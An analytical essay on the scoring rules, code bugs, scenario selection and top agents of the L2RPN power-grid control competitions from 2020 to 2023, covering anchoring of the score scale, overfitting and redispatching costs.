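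The 2020 score also penalizes a blackout only for the time left in the scenario. In the example, an agent loses 0.05 points for a game over in the last five minutes, whereas in 2019 it would have lost its score for the entire scenario. This is a more reasonable way to compare agents that fail at different times, and it removed the total loss that had made teams so cautious. But it makes late blackouts count for very little, even though a real blackout does no less harm because the scenario's data is about to end.

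### Steep slopes around zero

The organizers, Marot and colleagues, also wrote that the conversion around 0 was sometimes too harsh and that an agent could lose up to 20 points over a few time steps. Such a loss is possible because of how the scale is anchored.

Below zero, the score runs from -100 for failing at once to 0 for failing when do-nothing does. If do-nothing fails at step d, these 100 points are spread over d steps, so each step an agent loses relative to do-nothing costs it 100/d points. In the example, d is 504 and a step costs 0.2 points, which is harmless. The earlier do-nothing fails, the more each step is worth:

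| Do-nothing fails at | Time into the scenario | Cost of failing 3 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Step 504 | 42 hours | 0.6 points |
| Step 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 3 points |
| Step 30 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 10 points |
| Step 15 | 1 hour 15 minutes | 20 points |

Three steps can lower the score by 20 points only if do-nothing fails after an hour and a quarter. It can fail that early when a scenario begins with overloaded lines, since the simulator disconnects them after a few steps. Marot and colleagues call these scenarios hot starts. They found three in the adaptability track that seemed impossible because the agents had no time to prepare, and recommended a test to filter out such cases.

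In a scenario like this, all the agents may fail within the first hour or two, and an operator would see little difference between them. But failing 15 minutes before the do-nothing baseline lowers the score by 20 points, while failing 15 minutes after it, with almost the whole week left, raises the score by only about a tenth of a point. The score therefore penalizes an agent that tries something bold and fails slightly sooner as if it had made a serious mistake.

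Because the total is an average over 24 scenarios, losing 20 points in one scenario lowers it by 0.83. That is large enough to change the order of second and third place in the adaptability track, which were only 0.06 points apart, at 49.32 and 49.26. Marot and colleagues do not report that the steep slope changed any ranking.

The slope can also be steep above zero, where 80 points are spread over the steps between do-nothing's failure and the end of the week. If do-nothing fails at step 2,000, only 16 steps remain, and each is worth 5 points. Surviving 20 minutes longer than do-nothing then earns 20 points, compared with 0.2 points in the main example.

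Both problems come from using the do-nothing agent as the zero point. This was a natural choice because it adjusts for difficulty, and surviving 500 steps is a better result in a hard week than in an easy one. But it makes the scale depend entirely on when one program happens to fail, which is a rather arbitrary measure of difficulty. The organizers suggested softening the conversion for agents that do only slightly worse than do-nothing.

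### The description and the public code

Grid2Op includes a scoring class that, according to its documentation, computes the same score as in the 2020 competitions. Most of it matches the contest page, including the four anchors and the interpolation between them, but it differs in three places.

The factor of 12 comes from the blackout charge. To calculate the cost of losses and redispatching, Grid2Op converts megawatts to megawatt-hours by multiplying by the step length in hours. For a blackout, it adds up the demand in megawatts at every step and multiplies the sum by a price, without converting to megawatt-hours. With five-minute steps, this makes unserved energy 12 times as expensive as it would be with the conversion. The file contains no separate β.

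A β of 12 meets the contest page's condition that β be greater than 1. The value looks more like an accident than a decision, because it depends on the length of a step. With 15-minute steps, the same code would charge only 4 times the energy price. The code also uses a slightly different price for blackouts, that of the most expensive generator on the grid, whether or not it is running, so the real factor can be higher than 12.

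The anchor for 100 points has a more obvious fault. The code should calculate energy losses by subtracting consumption from generation, but it reads the consumption data twice and stores the second copy under the name meant for generation. The difference is always zero, so the anchor, which is 80% of that difference, is also zero. In this version, a score of 100 requires running the grid at no cost. An older copy of the file in the Grid2Op documentation contains the same line, but two disabled lines just above it, from an earlier version, did read the generation data.

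The effect is to make savings on losses worth one fifth of the published amount:

| | As described | As coded |
|---|---|---|
| Cost that scores 100 in the example | €107,520 | €0 |
| Losses cut by 5% | 85 | 81 |
| Losses cut by 20% | 100 | 84 |
| Losses cut by 5%, do-nothing also finishes | 25 | 5 |

Even with the name corrected, the code would compare a sum of megawatts with sums of money, because it also leaves out the price and the conversion to hours at this point. In the example, this would put the 100-point anchor at 32,256, and an agent would have to cut its losses by 76% to reach it.

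The third difference concerns scenarios that do-nothing can finish. The code drops the 80-point anchor only if the cost of do-nothing exactly equals the cost of the run that reconnects lines and cannot fail. It does not check whether do-nothing reached the end. If no line ever goes out of service, the two runs are identical and the rule works as described. But if a line goes out for maintenance and do-nothing doesn't reconnect it afterwards, the losses will usually differ a little, and the code treats the scenario as one that do-nothing failed.

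Suppose the do-nothing agent finishes the example week with such a line still out, which raises its losses by 1%. Its cost is €135,744, compared with €134,400 for an agent that only reconnects the line. According to the contest page, the second agent should get about 5 points for this small saving, but the code gives it 80. Saving €1,344, about the cost of a ten-second blackout, therefore raises the score from 0 to 80. On the robustness track, where an opponent disconnected lines every day, exactly equal costs would have been rare.

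It is unclear whether the competition server ran this file. During the NeurIPS contest, the server used Grid2Op version 1.2.2. *Recent Releases of Grid2Op* (ecosyste.ms, 2026) includes the 2021 release notes for version 1.6.0, which mention a correction to the public 2020 score "to reflect the score used during these competitions". The error involved the do-nothing agent and the agent that reconnects lines. This suggests that the organizers scored the contests with a separate program and later adjusted the public file to match it. That correction may have introduced the line that reads the wrong data, in which case the line never affected the prizes.

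If the server had the same fault, the teams were competing for only a fifth of the points they had been promised for saving energy. Either way, researchers who score their agents with the public class get the misplaced anchor. The error hardly matters for an agent that fails in most scenarios, because the 100-point anchor doesn't affect scores below 80 as long as do-nothing fails too. It matters most for an agent that finishes its scenarios and then tries to reduce the losses, because a 20% saving earns 84 points instead of 100.

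## How the 2020 test scenarios were chosen and kept hidden

A team's result in the NeurIPS 2020 contest was its average score over 24 weeks, so it depended heavily on which weeks the organizers picked. In their review of the contest, Marot and colleagues say they chose weeks to represent the problems real operators face, such as lines overloaded by high demand or a surge of renewable power. According to the CodaLab page, the organizers "cherry picked" the weeks to offer different levels of difficulty.

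### Two weeks from every month

Each test set contained two weeks from every month of the year. This made the test more representative than in 2019, when the scenarios covered only winter conditions, but it also added some easier weeks. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) reran several agents on one of the original test sets and found that the weeks from November to March were the hardest.

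The scenario design may still have been undecided when the contest began. In slides from 23 July 2020, two weeks into the warm-up phase, Marot described 10 to 20 scenarios lasting three to seven days. The final version had 24 scenarios, each lasting a full week.

The rules on CodaLab allowed for such changes. The training data would stay the same unless a major problem came up, but everything else could change slightly after the warm-up. Most of the changes the organizers announced concerned software, as in Donnot (2020), *Packages update for Neurips final phase*, a forum post from the day before the validation phase. Marot and colleagues also mention using the warm-up to adjust the difficulty of the validation set, but they don't say whether they made it easier or harder.

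The organizers tuned the test weeks to be challenging for agents of the time. This was sensible, because a contest in which everybody fails or everybody succeeds is useless for ranking. But it means the organizers partly chose the general level of the scores, so an average of 45 points describes an agent's performance relative to those weeks.

The organizers chose the validation and test weeks by the same method, so a team's validation score was a fair estimate of its test score unless the team had fitted its agent to the validation weeks.

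### Lines that fail without warning

The contest had two tracks, each with a different kind of uncertainty. The robustness track took place on a region of 36 substations. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) reports that an opponent in this track disconnected one line at a random time in every 24-hour period, and that the agent could not reconnect it for four hours. To survive the whole week, an agent had to get through seven attacks.

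The opponent picked the line to attack at random, weighting each line by its present loading divided by its average loading. A line that averages 40% of its limit and is now at 60% has a weight of 1.5. A line that always runs at 80% has a weight of 1, even though it is closer to its limit. The opponent therefore tended to attack lines that were more heavily loaded than usual, which made the attacks dangerous without directing most of them at the same few busy lines.

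The organizers also limited the opponent to keep the task possible. It could attack only ten lines, all of which also went out of service for maintenance, so agents would already have dealt with their absence in training. They did not try to train an opponent to find the most harmful attacks, because that would have required a variety of reliable agents to train it against.

The region has 59 lines, so 49 of them were never attacked. N-1 security covers the loss of any single line or power plant, but an agent could do very well on this track without being prepared for most of those losses.

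### An unfamiliar energy mix

The adaptability track used the full grid of 118 substations and tested whether agents could cope with a changing supply of power. Teams received training data for five energy mixes, with renewables providing between 10% and 30% of the energy. The test weeks came from four other mixes that the organizers kept secret, with renewable shares of 17%, 22%, 27% and 32%.

The first three mixes lie between ones the agents could have trained on. The last is slightly outside that range, and Marot and colleagues included it to see whether agents could extrapolate. Grid operators would want to know this because the share of renewables keeps growing, so an agent trained on past years will eventually face a mix it has never seen.

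### What the teams could find out

After each submission in the validation phase, a team got its score, its survival time in each week, a plot of the operating cost at each step, and an animation of one scenario. The team could see if its agent always failed on, for example, the Thursday evening of the seventh week, and could keep changing the agent until it got through that evening. The demand, generation and maintenance data remained hidden, as did the times and targets of the attacks.

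The rules limited teams to 20 submissions a day and 1,000 per phase. Few teams can have come near either limit, since Marot and colleagues counted about 2,700 submissions in the validation phase and 64 teams on the leaderboard, or about 42 submissions per team.

The organizers disclosed the opponent's design, and teams could train against the same program that would attack them in the test. At least one team, Huawei's binbinchen, made good use of this. *Managing power grids through topology actions* describes how the team searched for useful switching actions, first in normal operation and then with important lines forcibly disconnected. The second search contributed 62 of the 208 actions its agent could choose from.

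This was legitimate preparation, and real operators also plan for the failure of particular lines. But they have to consider every line, while the team knew which ten to plan for.

### From validation to test

Keeping the test scenarios hidden seems to have worked well. According to Marot and colleagues, the best teams on both tracks finished the test in the same order as in the validation phase and with similar scores, except for UN_aiGridOperator, which lost about 10 points. That team came seventh on the robustness track with 34.72, and another 10 points would have put it level with third place.

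Marot and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting. UN_aiGridOperator had won a side contest for teams that published their entries during the validation phase, and the best of these public entries combined parts of earlier ones. This could explain the overfitting, because an agent built from the published parts that did best on the same 24 weeks has in effect been fitted to those weeks by many teams.

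The second-placed agent on the robustness track may also have lost several points in the final test. Omnes and colleagues give the top three agents 61.05, 52.42 and 45.00 on the NeurIPS scenarios, whereas their final test scores were 59.26, 46.89 and 44.62. *Managing power grids through topology actions* also reports 52.42 for binbinchen's agent on the contest's "online data set". If this means the validation set, the agent scored 5.5 points lower in the test but stayed second.

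Some of these differences may be due to luck. *Managing power grids through topology actions* ran each of its agents thirty times on the robustness track's 24 test weeks, which the organizers had provided. Only the random seed changed between runs, which presumably changed the times and targets of the attacks. The scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. For instance, a simple rule-based agent from the Huawei team averaged 38.44, but half of its runs scored below 35.75 or above 40.81.

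The final ranking was based on a single run. If two agents' scores each vary independently by about 4.2 points, the difference between them varies by about 6. Second and third place on the robustness track were 2.27 points apart. Even if that was the true difference between the two agents, a new set of attacks would reverse their order about one time in three. The winner was 12.37 points ahead, and a gap of that size would be reversed only about one time in fifty. The winner was probably the best agent, but the order of the next few teams is much less certain. (These figures borrow the variation from other agents, which ran on a later version of the simulator, so they are only a rough guide.)

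The same variation can mislead a team when it chooses between versions of its agent. Suppose a team submits 40 equally good versions whose scores vary independently by 4.2 points. The best of them will score about 9 points above its true level, and the team should expect to lose those points if it enters that version in the test. A loss of 10 points could therefore come from picking the luckiest version, even if the agent hadn't learned the validation weeks in any detail.

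### The same agents with and without attacks

An earlier contest in 2020, at the WCCI conference, used the same 36-substation grid but had no opponent. Omnes and colleagues tested three of the best agents from the NeurIPS robustness track on the scenarios of both contests, along with zenghsh3, which came second at WCCI. They also tested an agent whose only action is to reconnect lines when the rules allow it.

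| Agent | Built for | Score at WCCI | Score at NeurIPS | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agent | NeurIPS | 71.21 | 61.05 | 86% |
| binbinchen | NeurIPS | 63.97 | 52.42 | 82% |
| lujixiang | NeurIPS | 73.73 | 45.00 | 61% |
| zenghsh3 | WCCI | 58.21 | 19.10 | 33% |
| Reconnection only | Baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 | 42% |
| Do-nothing | Baseline | 0.00 | 0.00 | |

zenghsh3's score dropped from 58.21 to 19.10 with attacks. The organizers' expert system scored higher at NeurIPS, at about 25, and an agent that only reconnects lines scored just 8 points lower. Teams could not have foreseen this drop from the WCCI leaderboard alone.

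The fall in scores probably understates how much the attacks shortened agents' survival, because they also make the do-nothing agent, which defines a score of zero, fail sooner. That agent never reconnects anything, so every attacked line stays out for the rest of the week. By the approximate formula for survival time, an agent that fails at step 1,500 of 2,016 scores 46 if the do-nothing agent fails at step 800, but 54 if attacks make the do-nothing agent fail at step 400.

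The reconnection-only agent's score shows how low the zero point is. At WCCI, where maintenance caused the only outages an agent could not prevent, this agent earned 25.75 points, 44% of zenghsh3's score. A positive score may therefore mean only that an agent switches lines back on.

The three NeurIPS agents also beat zenghsh3 on the WCCI scenarios, which had no attacks. Omnes and colleagues suggest that training against an opponent may have made the agents better in general, but caution that they had only one strong WCCI agent to compare. The NeurIPS teams may also have benefited from more time. According to CodaLab's *L2RPN WCCI 2020 Competition* (2020), WCCI teams had about six weeks before the test, while the NeurIPS contest ran for sixteen. NeurIPS teams could also learn from the code that the winning WCCI team published during the NeurIPS contest.

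The comparison is stronger evidence about the scenarios than about training methods. Adding one line failure a day made a leading agent perform poorly, and lujixiang, which scored highest without attacks, came third with them.

### Weeks that nobody finished

Nine of the 24 test weeks on the robustness track and seven of those on the adaptability track were not finished by any agent. Marot and colleagues reviewed these weeks to judge whether a better agent could have finished them.

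| Track | Weeks | The organizers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 4 | Hard, but apparently solvable by switching alone |
| Robustness | 3 | Would have needed redispatching as well |
| Robustness | 2 | Nearly impossible without voltage control or load shedding, which agents did not have |
| Adaptability | 4 | Hard, but apparently possible |
| Adaptability | 3 | Infeasible, because many lines were overloaded from the start |

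On the robustness track, seven of the nine weeks that no agent finished fell between November and March, when high demand leaves less spare capacity on the lines. On the adaptability track, all seven unfinished weeks had mixes with 27% or 32% renewables. The two with the 27% mix were among the three weeks with impossible starts. The other five had the 32% mix, which was outside the training range. Within that range, every week with a manageable start was finished by at least one agent.

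This looks like a failure to extrapolate, but the grid itself may be the reason. In all four of the hard but possible weeks, a large amount of renewable power had to flow out of a single substation, number 61, and in some of them overloads occurred in the south at the same time. More renewable power makes this harder for any agent, even one trained on the same mix. Separating the two explanations would require training agents on the 32% mix and seeing whether they finish these weeks.

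Selecting the three impossible starts was a mistake. An agent that begins with many overloads has time for only two or three changes before the lines disconnect. A human operator would rarely be in this position, because the previous shift would have started preparing hours earlier.

Filtering out these three weeks would have been fairly easy, but it is generally hard to know beforehand whether a week is feasible. If any agent finishes the week, a solution exists, but if every available agent fails, the week may be impossible or the agents may not be good enough.

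Trying everything is also impractical. The robustness grid has 66,918 ways to rewire a single substation, nearly 98% of them at one large hub. There are about 300 trillion possible sequences of three such changes, and a week has 2,016 steps. Redispatching adds a continuous range of choices. The opponent makes the question harder, because the same week of demand and generation may be manageable with one set of attacks and hopeless with another. In the thirty reruns in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, the best agent finished only four of the 24 weeks every time.

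Even after the contest, it was not always clear how hard a scenario was. Marot and colleagues classed two weeks as nearly impossible, including one in December. But in their detailed account of that week, they say the winning agent survived a severe attack and then failed after a later one that a human could most probably have handled. An even worse event later in the week might explain the difference, but the two assessments are hard to reconcile.

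### What an impossible week does to the average

If all agents fail an impossible week at about the same time as do-nothing, they all score about 0 for it. Their ranking stays the same, but the average and the gaps between agents shrink. With three such weeks out of 24, an average difference of 8 points over the other 21 weeks becomes 7 over all 24. An impossible start can also add noise, because the score is steep around zero.

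These weeks also make the scores look worse than they are. On the adaptability track, there were seven weeks that no agent finished. An agent that scored 0 on those and finished the other 17, but saved nothing on energy losses, would average at most 56.7. The winner's 51.06 is not far from that figure, though it seems mediocre on a scale that goes up to 100.

Agents get credit for the time they survive, so even an unfinished week can help compare them. The winner of the robustness track averaged 59.26 points over 24 weeks, of which it finished 15. No team earned the extra points for reducing losses, so each finished week was worth at most 80 points, and the 15 finished weeks contributed at most 50 points to the average. The winner must therefore have averaged roughly 25 points or more on the nine weeks it failed to finish.

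Very easy weeks have a similar effect on the average, since an agent that only matches a successful do-nothing run also scores 0. A score of 0 can therefore come from a week that was impossible for any agent or one that required no action. The average doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it doesn't measure the share of weeks an agent would survive.

### Hard weeks and ordinary years

Because the organizers picked weeks for their difficulty, the average also poorly predicts how an agent would do over a normal year. For example, an agent that finishes 98% of ordinary weeks and half of the hard ones would finish 74% of a test set with 12 of each. In a year with 47 ordinary weeks and 5 hard ones, it would finish 93%. That would still mean three or four blackouts a year, which no grid operator could accept.

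The bias can also go the other way. Daily attacks on ten lines are presumably much harsher than what a region of this size normally experiences. But the opponent never disconnected two lines at once or attacked a power plant, and the simulator did not model voltage problems. An agent with a good average might do badly in an ordinary week that included one of these events.

Hand-picked weeks are still better for ranking agents. Most random weeks would probably be easy enough for all the good agents to finish, so the organizers would need many more of them to tell the agents apart. To estimate how often an agent would fail in normal operation, they would have to run it on a large random sample of weeks. This was possible after the contest, because teams had to publish their code to receive a prize and the scenario generator was also public.

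## What the best agents of 2020 did with the score

Baidu's team, rl_agent, won both tracks of the NeurIPS contest. Marot and colleagues give these final scores for the top five:

| Rank | Robustness track | Score | Adaptability track | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rl_agent | 59.26 | rl_agent | 51.06 |
| 2 | binbinchen | 46.89 | kunjietang | 49.32 |
| 3 | lujixiang | 44.62 | lujixiang | 49.26 |
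| 4 | djmax008 | 43.16 | djmax008 | 42.70 |
| 5 | tlEEmCES | 41.38 | TonyS | 28.02 |

According to L2RPN, the same three teams took the top places on both tracks, so binbinchen and kunjietang both belong to the team led by Huawei. (The winners' own paper, by Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management*, lists adaptability scores exactly half as large, without explanation. The ranking is the same.)

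An agent that finished every week with ordinary energy losses would have scored about 80, so even the winner was well short of keeping the power on throughout. The winner still did far better than the organizers' expert system, which scored about 25 on the robustness track. About 15 teams beat the expert system on that track, and about half as many did on the adaptability track.

### Training on survival alone

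The winning team rewarded its agent only for the time it survived. Survival time was a good substitute for the score because an agent that fails is scored almost entirely on how long it survived, and every agent failed in many of the weeks.

Zhou and colleagues describe how the agent chose its actions. A neural network proposed 100 switching actions. The agent simulated each of them, discarded those that broke the rules, and took the one with the lowest value of

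risk = highest value, over all lines, of (current / thermal limit)

The agent ignores energy losses when it makes this choice. If one switching action brings the most heavily loaded line down to 85% of capacity and raises losses by 3%, while another brings it down to 86% and cuts losses by 3%, the agent takes the first.

The team trained the network with an evolutionary method. It made many copies of the network with small random changes, ran each copy through simulated scenarios, and shifted the network towards the changes that earned the highest rewards. The method needs only one number per run, so the team could have used the contest score itself as the reward, but it evidently saw no need to.

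Marot and colleagues report that the three leading teams on the robustness track had been stuck at around 45 points since the middle of the contest. Baidu introduced evolutionary training ten days before the end and gained about 10 points.

### Why nobody earned the points for lower losses

Agents could earn up to 20 points in each week for reducing energy losses, but no team earned any. The organizers wondered how hard the task was and how large the incentive should have been.

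The incentive to cut losses was, in principle, large enough to change the ranking. Second and third place on the adaptability track were 0.06 points apart, which is 1.44 points over 24 weeks. The third-placed team could have moved up by cutting losses by 1.5% in a single week that it finished without redispatching. If the server had the fault in the public scoring code, which reduces the points for cutting losses to a fifth, the team would have needed a 7.5% cut in that week.

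Agents could gain more by surviving longer than by cutting losses, though. Every agent failed to finish the same nine of the 24 robustness weeks, so the winner finished at most 15. Its new training method gained it 10 points. To gain as many by cutting losses, it would have had to cut them by at least 16% in every week it finished. Teams had good reason to work on survival while they were still finding ways to improve it.

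The position of the top anchor explains much less. Agents probably couldn't achieve a 20% cut in most weeks, so none could expect 100 points. But the scale is linear between 80 and 100, so an agent would still have earned a point for a cut of just 1%.

Physics may have been a bigger obstacle. *Paradigm and Paradox in Topology Control of Power Grids* (2018) cites a theorem that removing any link from a circuit made up only of current sources and resistors increases the total losses. For example, two parallel 1-ohm lines carrying 400 amperes each lose a total of 320 kilowatts. If one line is opened, the other carries 800 amperes and loses 640 kilowatts. Splitting a substation also removes a connection, so it cannot reduce losses in such a circuit either.

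Alternating current in a transmission grid divides between lines mainly according to their reactance, the opposition caused by a line's magnetic field. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply, and switching sometimes saves energy. Suppose the two lines have the same reactance, but the second has a resistance of 5 ohms. They still carry about 400 amperes each and now lose 960 kilowatts together. Opening the second line cuts the loss to 640 kilowatts, but leaves the connection dependent on one line.

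Redispatching doesn't help, because each megawatt-hour moved costs as much as two megawatt-hours of losses. An agent therefore has to find the few switches that save energy without endangering the grid. Most of the switches it makes to relieve overloads probably raise losses slightly, which would explain why no team earned even a few of these points by accident.

The last possible reason the teams did not switch to cut losses on a calm grid is the risk of a blackout. In the example week used earlier, where do-nothing fails a quarter of the way through, a blackout at a random moment leaves an agent with 17.5 points on average. A 5% cut in losses raises the score for a finished week from 80 to 85, so the switch improves the expected score unless it raises the chance of a blackout by more than about 7 percentage points. In underlying costs, however, the switch saves €6,720 and risks about €40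 million, so an increase of about one in 6,000 is enough to cancel the saving.

Teams most likely put survival first and never seriously worked on losses. Marot and colleagues found no agent that continuously optimized them. At least one team did have costs in mind. *A winning approach of NeurIPS_2020_L2RPN_Comp*, a summary by lujasone from the third-placed team, lists lower operating costs as a goal and describes the combination of rewards as key. But because teams put so little effort into reducing losses, the contest can't show how hard that is to do.

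Later work had the same priorities. *PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022) trained an agent on line loading, with a bonus of 500 for finishing and a penalty of 300 for failing. The reward contained no prices, yet the agent scored 61.48 on a set of hidden robustness weeks where the 2020 winner scored 61.05.

### Waiting, reconnecting and simulating

The leading agents shared a few simple rules, and most of these make sense both for the score and for a real grid.

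The best agents of 2020 did nothing while every line was well below its limit. Huawei's agent, for example, acted only when a line exceeded 90% of its limit. The rule dates from 2019, and Zetto and colleagues report that all later L2RPN solutions used it. It suits the 2020 score, which gives no credit for spare capacity, and it avoids pointless switching.

But the rule depends only on the present loading. The agent does nothing when two parallel lines are each at 70%, although neither could carry the full load if the other failed. An operator bound by N-1 security would have to act before a line failed.

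*Managing power grids through topology actions* tested an agent that does look ahead in this way. For each possible switch, the modified Huawei agent simulated the loss of each of several important lines and noted the highest resulting loading. It then chose the switch for which this loading was lowest. The average score of the rule-based version rose from 38.44 to 41.88, though some of the gain may have come from the 300 actions added to its original list of 208.

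A second change raised the score to 48.90. When every line was loaded below 80%, the agent returned substations to their original wiring if simulation showed that this would help. Van der Sar and colleagues credit the 2020 winner with introducing this rule to the contests. Neither precaution earns points directly, but both helped the agent survive the opponent's daily attacks, so the opponent brought the score closer to what an operator would want.

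A version with reinforcement learning scored 49.12, which is not a significant improvement. Huawei's agent on the adaptability track was also a rule-based program. It simulated an ordered list of about 200 switches and came second, only 1.74 points behind Baidu.

Agents also reconnected lines as soon as the rules allowed. This usually adds capacity and costs nothing, so it makes sense in the simulator, where a line is always fit for use after the waiting time. *Managing power grids through topology actions* points out that somebody has to inspect a real line after an unplanned outage, so an operator could not adopt this rule without adding that check.

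The same reservation does not apply to simulating an action before taking it, since operators do this too. Even the teams with trained neural networks did not rely on the network's output alone.

### What free switching led to

The score charged nothing for switching, and the rules allowed one substation change every five minutes, or 288 a day. The best agents came nowhere near that. Marot and colleagues counted these substation changes over all the robustness scenarios:

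| Agent | Substation changes | Substations used | Longest unbroken sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agent | 299 | 18 | 6 |
| binbinchen | 173 | 20 | 5 |
| lujixiang | 296 | 16 | 15 |

The winner's total works out to just under two changes a day over 24 weeks, or somewhat more counting only the time it survived. The wording is not entirely clear on whether the totals count every operation or only different ones. If they count only different ones, the agents switched more often than this. For all three agents, more than 70% of the sequences were a single change, after which the agent went back to waiting.

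The waiting rule seems to have had much of the effect that a penalty for switching would have had. The cooldown also gave agents a reason to act less often.

The organizers, too, wanted agents to prefer switching over redispatching, and an operator who did the same would save money. In *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), an agent that combined the two needed an average of 396 MW of redispatching, compared with 988 MW for the baseline.

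Long sequences are harder to justify. A sequence of fifteen changes, one every five minutes, takes 75 minutes, and lujixiang's longest sequences involved up to seven substations. If a switch jams halfway through, the grid is left in a state that was only meant to last five minutes. An operator would want to know that each intermediate state is safe, but the score requires only that the grid does not collapse. Marot and colleagues thought operators might prefer the winner's style, which used a moderate number of substations and medium-length sequences.

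In one July week, the improved rule-based agent from *Managing power grids through topology actions* began switching the topology back and forth erratically, probably because the load on the fullest line was hovering around the 90% threshold. The paper, which has co-authors at the grid operators RTE and TenneT, calls this "not ideal for a real substation". The agent still finished the week, and the switching did not hurt its score. This is a gap between the score and good operation, though the evidence comes from one week of one run.

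### How two teams treated redispatching

The Huawei team left out redispatching. In an account reprinted in AI4REALNET's *MORL Extension of PPO for L2RPN (Grid2Op)*, the team says that redispatching almost always cost far more than it brought in.

That is true for saving energy, but it looks like a misjudgment if the aim is to prevent a blackout. In the example week, redispatching 100 MW for a whole day lowers the score by about a quarter of a point, while a blackout halfway through the week lowers it by more than 50 points. The organizers also judged that three of the robustness weeks nobody finished would have needed redispatching. The team may still have been right to keep its learning problem small.

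Baidu's agent did use redispatching. Chauhan and colleagues report that it had extra redispatching actions for certain situations, such as weeks in March, which the team had chosen from experience. It also had fixed sequences of switches at three substations for heavy overloads. According to Marot and colleagues, it was one of the few agents to use the date and time.

A special rule for March could reflect a real seasonal pattern or be a patch for particular validation weeks. The winner's score held up well in the final test, which suggests that its methods as a whole were not badly overfitted. But one of the March test weeks was among those that no agent finished.

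In another hidden March week, the winner survived to the end by redispatching, while PowRL used only switching and failed after 96.3% of the week. With the example week's numbers, PowRL's run would score about 76 despite six hours without power. A run that finished after redispatching 100 MW all week would score about 78, only two points more.

Huawei also warns that its trained agent might be overfitted. Chauhan and colleagues report that the agent scored 52.42 on the hidden weeks but only 3.96 on the 24 practice weeks supplied to participants, none of which it finished. *Managing power grids through topology actions* also reports that the agent did poorly on a later version of the simulator, so the software version may partly explain its low scores.

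According to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), the two best agents of the following year's contest both reused the previous winner's switching actions.

### Twenty actions in four hours

The best-documented example of the winner's behavior comes from a December week on the robustness track. At 6 a.m. on December 11, the opponent disconnected a very high-voltage line that supplied much of the demand in the northeast of the grid. The power moved to smaller lines, overloading some and pushing others close to their limits. Demand then kept rising until 10 a.m., causing new overloads as the agent dealt with the earlier ones.

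The winning agent took 20 actions in those four hours, an average of one every 12 minutes. The actions involved seven substations, and some were part of combined sequences of three to five changes. The other agents did not survive this attack.

Marot and colleagues call some of the sequences superhuman because operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. No human operator tried the same scenario, so this is an expert judgment, not a measured comparison. The judgment is still good evidence that the grid had more flexibility than an operator would probably have found in the time available.

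A while later the opponent attacked again, and the agent failed. The organizers thought a human could most probably have handled this second attack, but they did not explain what the agent did wrong.

The earlier success counted toward the score however the week ended. Surviving one day longer than its rivals earned an agent about 11 to 15 points for the week, depending on when the do-nothing baseline failed, or roughly half a point in the final average.

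Under N-1 security, the grid should have been ready to lose that line at 6 a.m. To an operator, the 20 emergency actions would suggest that it was not. Preparing for the loss might have required expensive redispatching, or might have been impossible with the actions available. But agents had little reason to try, because the score did not distinguish between narrowly avoiding failure and having an uneventful morning.

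### The organizers' assessment

Marot and colleagues concluded that an agent like this is better suited to assisting an operator than to running the grid alone. In the December week, for example, it could have suggested sequences that a person would not have found, and the person could have stepped in when it failed at something easier. This only works if the operator can tell when the agent is likely to fail, which the 2020 score did not test. The organizers added this to the next contest by requiring agents to raise alarms.

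They also wrote that the combination of safety and energy losses "could be framed differently in the future", and called continuously reducing losses a valuable next step. They did not say how they would change the score. Simply offering more points for reducing losses would have been risky, because the existing points already made it worth accepting a much greater chance of blackout than the costs justified.

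## The 2022 and 2023 scores: new prices and weighted goals

In 2022 agents gained two new ways to relieve an overloaded line, curtailment and batteries, and the organizers had to set a price for each. They kept the 2020 scale of -100 to 100 and changed only the costs used to calculate the score. The 2023 Paris Region edition changed the scoring more, ranking agents on a weighted sum of three scores for running the grid, warning the operator, and using renewable energy.

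### The cheapest way to relieve a line

In the 2022 design by Serré and colleagues, each megawatt-hour of redispatched or curtailed production costs the marginal price on the energy market, while batteries have a fixed cost per megawatt-hour. RTE's cost function for that contest sets the battery cost at €10 for each megawatt-hour charged or discharged.

Suppose a line from a windy region in the north to a city in the south is overloaded for two hours. The line would be safe if generators in the north fed in 50 MW less and generators in the south fed in 50 MW more, a change of 100 MWh on each side. The marginal price is €40 per MWh.

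| Remedy | Charge in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Switching, if a suitable switch exists | €0 |
| A northern battery charges, a southern one discharges | €2,000 |
| A northern gas plant produces less, a southern one more | €8,000 |
| A northern wind farm produces less, a southern gas plant more | €8,000 |

Curtailing the wind farm costs as much as redispatching here because the southern plant has to produce more than planned to replace the lost output. The cost function counts that extra production as redispatching.

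Batteries are the second-cheapest remedy, after switching. Returning them to their earlier charge costs another €2,000, but even then they cost less than redispatching whenever the marginal price is above €20. However, they fill up or run empty, so they suit an evening peak better than several days of congestion.

The score assumes that both sides of a redispatch cost the full price, but under cost-based rules such as Germany's, a gas plant that has to produce less returns the money it saves on fuel. If the northern plant saves €35 per megawatt-hour and the southern one spends €40, the operator pays a net €500. A wind farm has no fuel to save, so curtailing it costs the operator the full €4,000 for the southern plant, plus compensation for any subsidy the wind farm loses. An operator would therefore much rather redispatch than curtail, while the 2022 score assigned both the same cost.

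The flat battery fee is easier to defend, since wear depends on how much a battery is used and hardly at all on the price of power. But €10 may be too low. A battery that costs €200,000 per megawatt-hour of capacity and lasts 5,000 full cycles loses €20 of its value for each megawatt-hour charged or discharged.

These prices probably had little influence on the ranking. In the example week from the 2020 score, an agent that finishes with ordinary losses gains less than 0.01 points by using batteries instead of redispatching. An agent that had also cut its energy losses by 20% would gain 4.5 points, but no team at NeurIPS had earned any points for losses.

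The organizers' baseline agent didn't choose its actions by price either. Apart from reconnecting lines, it used only curtailment and batteries, because Serré and colleagues wanted to show participants how the new actions worked.

### Three scores in one

The scoring class that RTE (2023) published for the Paris Region edition computes the following for each scenario:

final score = 0.6 × operation score + 0.25 × warning score + 0.15 × renewables score

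(In 2021 the weights had been 0.7 for operation and 0.3 for alarms, according to RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.icaps_2021_scores*.)

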